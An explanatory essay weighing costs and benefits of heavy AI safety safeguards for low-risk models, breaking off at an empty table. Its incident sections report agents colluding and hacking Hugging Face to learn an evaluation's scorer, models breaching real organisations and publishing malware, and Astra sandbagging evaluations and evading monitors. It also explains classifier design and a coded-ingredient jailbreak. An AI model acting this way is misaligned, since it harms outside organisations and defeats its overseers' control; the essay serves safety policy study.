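# Are heavy safety requirements justified for AI models that pose little risk today?

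## What are heavy safety requirements, and what is a low-risk model?

Companies that build large AI models can protect them against misuse and theft, but the stronger protections are expensive, take staff time and make the models somewhat less useful. Since 2023, many of the leading developers have published policies on when they will apply these protections. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was about to release Claude Opus 4 and had not established whether the model was dangerous enough to need the stronger set of protections in its policy. It applied them anyway because, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it wanted to test and refine them before it needed them.

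Whether other developers should have to do the same for models that may well be harmless depends partly on what "harmless" means and on exactly what would be required.

### Safeguards, light and heavy

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model; many documents call it a "mitigation" or "countermeasure". A heavy requirement is a rule, in law or in a company's own policy, that calls for safeguards that take a lot of money or staff time, cause long delays, or make the model much less useful. Safeguards come in four kinds, each ranging from light to burdensome.

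The most familiar requirements limit what users can obtain from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Anthropic therefore added classifiers to Claude Opus 4. These are separate AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They are meant to stop extended help with making a weapon, not questions about the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing cost and conceded that the classifiers may occasionally block legitimate questions.

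Separate measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's protections. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a thief who has broken in must either send them out slowly or cause a surge in traffic that the security systems can detect and block.

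Containment and monitoring matter most for agents, which are models that act on their own to carry out tasks, for instance by running programs. A developer can confine an agent to a closed computing environment, or log its actions and monitor the logs. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) promised to keep records of all internal use of its more dangerous future models for at least 30 days, and to monitor those records for unexpected attempts by the models to take real-world actions.

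Outside review and delay affect the decision to release a model. A developer can let external experts try to break the model's protections before launch, or delay the launch until they have tried and failed. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's policy changelog.

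These measures depend on one another. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model without its classifiers, and security against theft doesn't stop a customer with a jailbreak. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that could help with bioweapons, whose developer would need both reliable limits on its users and security strong enough to keep the weights from thieves. Heavy requirements therefore tend to come in packages, and the benefit of any single safeguard is hard to state without knowing which others are in place.

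### What makes a model low-risk

A model is low-risk if someone judges its expected severe harm to be small. The bar for "severe" is high. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model had to cause the devastation directly, and it had to be devastation that would not have happened without the model. A low-risk model can therefore still invent facts or help a fraudster.

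Developers usually judge for themselves whether their models are low-risk. In 2023 Anthropic concluded that Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous ability but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said the model sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk of harm by much.

A model's rating also depends on whether its safeguards are on or off. Risk before safeguards is the harm expected without them, and risk after safeguards is the harm expected with them. Anthropic chose risk before safeguards for its ratings in 2023. It reasoned that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly undo refusal training by fine-tuning (brief further training) for less than 1% of the original training cost. This choice also prevents a circular argument in which a developer whose model is safe only because of its classifiers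 cites the model's good record as a reason to drop them. The hard cases for heavy requirements are models that look safe even without safeguards.

A model's estimated risk also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measured added risk against what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. It refused to count other companies' models, because the danger of a rival's model does not make the same danger acceptable in one's own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A developer that counts rival models estimates marginal risk, the risk its model adds to everything that already exists, and will usually get a lower figure.

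Some models fall in a grey zone, where the developer can no longer show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. Claude Opus 4 was in this position at its release. Anthropic described a similar position in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the company's threshold for automating AI research but wrote that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

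Companies turn such judgements into duties by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a precise example, involving a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

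A risk threshold is the highest probability and severity of harm that a developer or government will accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced them. Most companies then published capability thresholds instead. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) finds them in nine of twelve company policies. Companies probably chose them because a developer can test whether a model correctly answers a hard virology question, but has no comparable test for the yearly probability of an attack. But every capability threshold contains an assumption about risk, and anyone who doubts that assumption will think the safeguards are required too early or too late.

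### The if-then commitment

In 2023 developers began to make if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs more time to prepare them. Anthropic published the first policy of this type on 19 September 2023, with advice from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR set out the general scheme a week later.

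Anthropic grouped its promises into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and carried no duties. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

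| | ASL-2: Claude 2 and similar models | ASL-3: more dangerous models to come |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Refusal training, rules on acceptable use, a classifier for harmful prompts | The same, plus automated detection of attempts at catastrophic misuse and prompt repair of jailbreaks |
| Security of weights | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Theft unlikely for criminal and terrorist groups, and expensive for states |
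| Monitoring | Regular tests for signs of ASL-3 abilities | Tests for signs of ASL-4 abilities, and logs of all internal use |
| Review before release | A published account of the model's abilities and limits | Many dozens of hours of attack by leading experts on each topic, without success |

The requirements in the left-hand column were light because Anthropic was already meeting most of them. The company expected those in the right-hand column to be a difficult, binding constraint that might become relevant within a year or two. A schedule of tests connected the two columns. Anthropic committed to testing for ASL-3 abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute before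 a model reached the dangerous ability itself.

The Carnegie Endowment paper presents the if-then commitment as a way to contain the spread of weapons expertise "while not requiring difficult and costly risk mitigations" for models that pose no such risk. METR hoped that the scheme would suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups did not have to agree on how likely the danger was, only on what to do if it appeared. Those who expected dangerous models soon would also expect heavy safeguards soon, while those who expected none would expect to do little beyond testing. Anthropic also saw the scheme as an incentive to solve safety problems, because a developer would have to solve those at one level before moving to the next.

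This approach works only if the tests do, and METR made its own promise conditional on that. It was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. A missed sign would leave a dangerous model under light requirements, while a false alarm would impose heavy requirements on a harmless one, which the scheme was meant to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment paper also acknowledges that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

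### Building, switching on and stopping

Requiring a safeguard can mean requiring a developer to build it, to switch it on for a given model, or to stop work until it exists. An objection to one of these requirements often doesn't apply to another, because they burden different people at different times.

Building safeguards takes engineers, money and, above all, time. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged that its later model Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them, but decided to implement them anyway. A company can build safeguards without users noticing.

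Safeguards begin to impose burdens when the developer switches them on. Classifiers then use computing power and block some innocent questions, and employees need a colleague's approval before they can access the model's weights. The developer can also switch the safeguards off again fairly easily. Anthropic kept the option to remove or adjust the protections on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold for requiring them.

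Stopping can burden a developer far more than either, because it goes without the model, or the next one, for as long as the stop lasts. Anthropic's 2023 policy reserved stopping for cases where security measures were not ready in time. If a test indicated that a model was nearing the next risk level and the security measures for that level existed, the company would activate them and continue training. If they did not exist, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger really was close, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. For bioweapons, METR distinguished between halting deployment and halting development. A developer that could not prevent users from getting help with weapons should not deploy the model, even internally. One that could not secure the weights should protect them as well as it could and build no more models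 with such abilities until its security was good enough.

A company that puts off building safeguards is thus relying on its own willingness to stop. The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that a company that reaches a threshold will not necessarily have the matching security, or be able to turn it on. Promises to stop are also less common than promises of safeguards. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, but METR finds conditions for halting development in only eight. One of the eight was Anthropic's, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of the RSP (February 2026).

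### The main answers

Some would require heavy safeguards now, arguing that nobody can fully rule out dangerous abilities in a model, even when its test results look clean. An if-then commitment requires them only once a model reaches a threshold, so that harmless models stay cheap to run. Others would have developers prepare the safeguards now and put them into force later, so developers pay to build them early but users don't bear the burden until they take effect. A fourth approach is to set levels aside and choose the measures that reduce the most risk for their cost.

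Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the burden of safety as the usefulness a developer gives up to get it. Someone who wants more safety can invent safeguards that provide more of it for the same sacrifice, or get the developer to sacrifice more. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies the same tradeoff within a single company's work. It proposes reserving expensive, highly safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, because a company that used them for every task would lose business to one that did not. A developer following that advice would have to sort tasks, as well as models, by whether they are low-risk.

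## How low is the risk from current models, and how well is it known?

Developers usually rate the catastrophic risk from their current models as "low" or "very low". This can mean that the risk is low before safeguards, after them, or compared with other models. A low rating that assumes safeguards are in place is not a reason to drop them.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ran a small test that separates the first two meanings. They asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly.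 So o1 and Gemini look similar with safeguards in place, but someone who stole the weights would get far more out of o1. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without their protections, so they tested knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a safety evaluation.

Until the spring of 2025, developers said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety practices, recorded the change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Between May and August of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. From then on, their case for safety depended on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the model weights.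 Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that these safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind published almost nothing. xAI claimed to have filters against chemical weapons, but its model didn't refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin.

By 2026, Anthropic had made its mitigations an explicit condition of its low-risk rating. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document that describes a model's tests at release), Anthropic (2026) judged that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations".

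### The latest ratings

Anthropic rates each new model in its system card and reassesses all its models together in periodic Risk Reports. The judgements in the table below are all the developers' own. They come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

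| Danger | Developer's judgement | Does it rest on safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (Claude Opus 5) | Low but not negligible | Yes, on classifiers, access controls and security for the weights |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons (Claude Opus 5) | Below Anthropic's threshold | No, on limits to the model's ability |
| Automation of AI research (Claude Opus 5) | Below Anthropic's threshold | No, on limits to the model's ability |
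| Models acting on aims nobody intended (all Anthropic models to mid-July 2026) | Low | Partly, on monitoring |
| Cyberattacks (GPT-6 Astra) | Critical level of ability | Yes, on stronger protections against misuse and misbehaviour |

Anthropic assumes, but is not certain, that Opus 5 could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It had already assumed this about weaker models, and the test results make the assumption reasonable. Opus 5 scored 59% on a set of virology questions that include images, where experts averaged 22%. It also reached Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus. On a test of evading gene-synthesis companies' order screening, it produced workable designs for 7 of 10 pathogens, below the 10 at which Anthropic begins to be concerned. Anthropic ran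 no trials with human participants because it judged Opus 5 to be no more dangerous than Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model it had already assessed.

The evidence is thinner for new weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, so Anthropic based Opus 5's lower rating partly on an experiment with only three runs. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. It had to deliver 30 designs that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none and was idle for its last eight hours. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews developers' safety documents, rejected using these results to support a lower rating. He argued that no smart user would let a model sit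 idle for eight hours in a $10,000 study, and that the risk depends on what a smart user can get out of the model.

How low the risk appears also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help people develop new weapons, but now asks whether it could functionally substitute for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but places the models below the newer threshold.

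In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models act on aims nobody intended, from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. Some of its senior people disagreed over whether to make the change. Anthropic had already mixed up the two labels in the system card for Mythos 5, whose summary gave this risk as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it in late June to match the "very low" in the body. The August rating also covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 and has not put it through the full set of pre-release tests.

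Much of the case for that rating depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are bad at concealing what they do. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, and that "low" is the right label given how uncertain the rest of the argument is.

OpenAI does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is low-risk before safeguards. It says that Astra, given the right tools, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. The case for releasing it depends on training against jailbreaks, tighter isolation inside the company and monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers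 pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Hiding its ability can distort estimates of its risk before safeguards, and evading monitors weakens one of those safeguards. OpenAI has seen this behavior mostly when testers instructed the model to do it, and rates Astra as better behaved than Sol overall. In a later correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

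Outside reviewers have confirmed only parts of this. METR tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that the results were consistent with its own conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers. METR also reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. After examining material that included non-public information, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. METR was criticising Anthropic's argument, so the rating may still be correct.

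Nobody outside Anthropic formally reviewed the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review but did not. Anthropic did have Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes comparing the draft with internal documents, and published the resulting criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record supports. This check was better than nothing, but its value is limited because Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed.

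### The grey zone in biology

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of Anthropic's RSP, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was high. This was despite a lot of effort, and more than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky expects developers to stay in this grey zone for a long time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince governments.

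The most direct public evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group. With groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people against five, so the main result mostly shows that hardly anyone succeeded. A secondary analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate.

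Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. He did not name it, so it is unclear whether he meant the one by Hong and colleagues.

The trial is some evidence that a model can outscore virologists on a test without making a novice competent in the laboratory. Anthropic suggests one reason in its Opus 5 system card, which is that even expert researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. If that explains the gap, it could shrink as models need less guidance and people get more practice. The trial cannot rule that out for 2026 models, which are also more knowledgeable. On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 12 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released two months earlier. The trial's participants were also novices, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a basic technical background,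 who may get more out of the same advice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

The grey zone was much shorter in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. By early September it had concluded that Astra had them. This was probably faster because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, but they can't ethically carry out a full biological attack to see whether a model helps.

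### A guess at the risk before safeguards

Few people have put a number on the risk from current models without their protections. In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a series of short posts, that the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if fully unmitigated. Expected deaths are an average weighted by probability, so a 5% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people counts as 50,000, and so does a steady series of smaller disasters that together kill 50,000 people a year. Greenblatt published no calculation behind the figure, so readers can't tell which of these he had in mind.

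In the same post he wrote that he did not think current risks were existentially high, and that a temporarily lower level of security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem like a big deal. These views are consistent, because fifty thousand deaths a year is more than occur on American roads but nowhere near enough to threaten human survival. Someone worried about extinction could call that risk low, though a regulator of cars or medicines would call it enormous.

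His guess covers all current models with all their protections removed, so it is little help in estimating how many lives any one safeguard saves. It also does not cover the risk that remained with the protections in place, which depends on whether they were working.

### Safeguards that were not running

The Next Web reported that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers it worries about.

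When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others were deliberate tests of the models. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It still retroactively raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

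About 50,000 people had a model without its biology classifiers for eleven months, and apparently nothing happened. This gives opponents of heavy requirements only weak evidence that the risk before safeguards is low, because very few of these contractors would have been looking for a weapon, and an event that might happen once in decades will usually not happen in eleven months. The episode is stronger evidence of a flaw in how the safeguards were applied. Anthropic was paying for classifiers on its ordinary traffic while another large channel had none, and a routine check that the classifiers were running on every channel would probably have caught this at little expense.

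### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its isolation. According to its technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Mowshowitz adds that the wider failures at OpenAI also corrupted part of its own training process. OpenAI paused some training and, according to its Astra system card, introduced stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the agents.

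Anthropic then found a similar failure. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5, published on a public library of Python code, ran on 15 systems. The evaluations lacked a closed network. Mowshowitz reports that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Three breaches in that many runs is about one in 47,000. That rate would be reassuring for a model used occasionally, but much less so for agents that a company runs by the million.

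The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. The environment was fully simulated, so no real system was harmed. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were off limits. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The institute's figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so it can complete more without starting more. The settings were also very different.

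These incidents undermine one premise behind the ratings, that the developer would notice if its models were misbehaving. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's report. The company had argued that its monitoring would reveal serious misalignment, yet for months it had missed its own models breaking into real organisations. The incidents do not directly refute the ratings, because developers use "low" for the risk of catastrophes such as thousands of deaths, and a break-in or 15 compromised systems falls far short of that.

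The incidents also show that the safeguards people most often argue about would not have prevented the break-ins. Classifiers that screen customers' questions don't stop an agent that escapes from a test. The two companies needed evaluation environments with no route to the internet, and someone to check that the routes were closed. That is ordinary engineering and probably costs much less than a delayed release. Continuous monitoring of agents is more demanding, and OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's outside use takes significant computing power. So the incidents support cheap, specific safeguards more clearly than they support a full package of heavy ones.

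A defender of heavier requirements can answer that these safeguards look specific only in hindsight. Anthropic admits that its February report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a developer that based its safeguards on the dangers listed there would have left the same gap.

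## What do heavy safeguards cost?

Training a classifier or disconnecting a network from the internet is mostly a one-off expense, but the computing power, the staff time spent on complaints, and the wrongly refused questions recur every day the model is in use. Besides spending money, developers lose staff attention and face delays, and users miss out on help when a model refuses them or is released late.

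### Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of two generations of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to avoid harm writes example questions and answers based on these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the examples.

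Two classifiers guard the main model. The input classifier checks the whole prompt and blocks it if the user asks for forbidden content or tries to set up a code that would disguise the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more innocent answers.

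The first prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the model blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

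The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with the prototype's broader rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. These figures are averages, and the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemist could find a model much less useful even if most users notice no change.

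Sharma and colleagues considered these figures low enough for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same figures had limited the system's viability. By then they had a system with lower overhead.

The main improvement in robustness came from a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Attackers had learned to get answers in codes that only the question explained, for example by having the model call chemical ingredients "food flavorings". Reading both made such tricks harder but increased computation by half. Cunningham and colleagues more than offset this increase by using a lightweight classifier to screen everything and a more compute-intensive one to check only what looked suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001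 system for detecting objects in images. In Cunningham and colleagues' final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity that the main model produces anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious flaws found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
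| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation needed for the classifiers fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and that refusals of harmless questions fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two computation figures are for different models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computation. But the table suggests that most of the fall is real, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% would be about 0.8%. The 87% fall in refusals overstates the improvement, because refusals fell by only about a third compared with the older system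 in the table.

The final system also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, and at the older system's rate they would have found about four. With so few flaws, luck could explain some of the difference.

The extra compute for classifiers therefore fell from 24% per answer in 2025 to 1% a year later, turning a serious argument against putting them on a low-risk model into a weak one. Anyone who rejects a safeguard because of the first measurement of its extra compute should check whether that figure is still current. Some of the reduction came from general progress. In the two-stage system, updating the more compute-intensive classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. The rest took deliberate work to make the classifiers more efficient, so developers can't count on the same fall for safeguards that nobody is working on.

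Other kinds of monitoring still take a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring of agents uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. OpenAI already uses a first stage that needs little computing power, in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, so it has less to gain from Anthropic's biggest saving. Its monitoring probably uses more computing power because it has a much broader job. The later stages examine whole sequences of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

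False alarms are also more disruptive when the system monitors agents. A mistaken refusal from a chatbot spoils one answer, but a false alarm about an agent can interrupt three teams and stop a training run. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

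Thorough checks also take time. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes how OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model separately from the conversation so that users don't have to wait. But a check that finishes after the answer has gone out can't block it.

### The staff work behind a classifier

Computing bills leave out most of the work of running classifiers across a large company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky lists what Anthropic had to do. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make them run smoothly and cheaply, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate work the classifiers blocked and decide which ones to exempt. The company also had to make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers and followed the same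 basic rules.

Exemptions and classifiers both need continuing attention. Anthropic exempts organisations it already has a relationship with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It then monitors how they use the exemption and can turn the classifiers back on. Staff also reward people who find jailbreaks, work with outside firms that search public forums and black markets for new ones, and retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. This work is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, went eleven months without biology classifiers.

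Much of this effort is needed whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. It would therefore take a larger share of a small developer's staff than of Anthropic's, even if the small developer could copy the classifiers for free. Karnofsky helped run the effort and thinks it succeeded, but he is unsure whether robustness to this kind of jailbreak was worth the energy it took, given what the same people could have done instead.

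### Security for the weights

Many of the 100-odd controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights are standard at security-conscious organisations, such as allowing staff computers to run only approved programs. Its limits on outbound data are less common. To introduce them, the company had to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. Some of the expense of these controls would probably have been worthwhile even if the weights had needed no special protection.

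The focus on weights may still have taken effort away from other security work. Karnofsky considers the outbound limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the outbound limits. If he is right, the outbound limits, which are among the most demanding controls, were not needed for the lower standard and were not enough to meet the higher one.

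Protection against governments would require far more. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described a security level called SL5, intended to withstand attacks by the best-resourced states. Karnofsky quotes its conclusion that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had no plausible way to make its models robust to state-backed attackers within about two years, unless it paused development, potentially for years, or released models only in very limited settings. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within that time. Karnofsky was defending a new policy that no longer committed Anthropic to meet this standard on its own, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but his conclusion is consistent with RAND's.

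What a developer must give up for "strong security" depends mostly on which attackers it is required to stop. It can defend against criminals with engineers and some inconvenience, but defending against the best-resourced states may mean giving up much of its business. That would be very hard to justify for a model whose theft would do little harm.

### Pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI delayed some of its research to add safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. It first stopped work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI notes that some research continued.

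In August, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, so its safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for the largest run held back in August.

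| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
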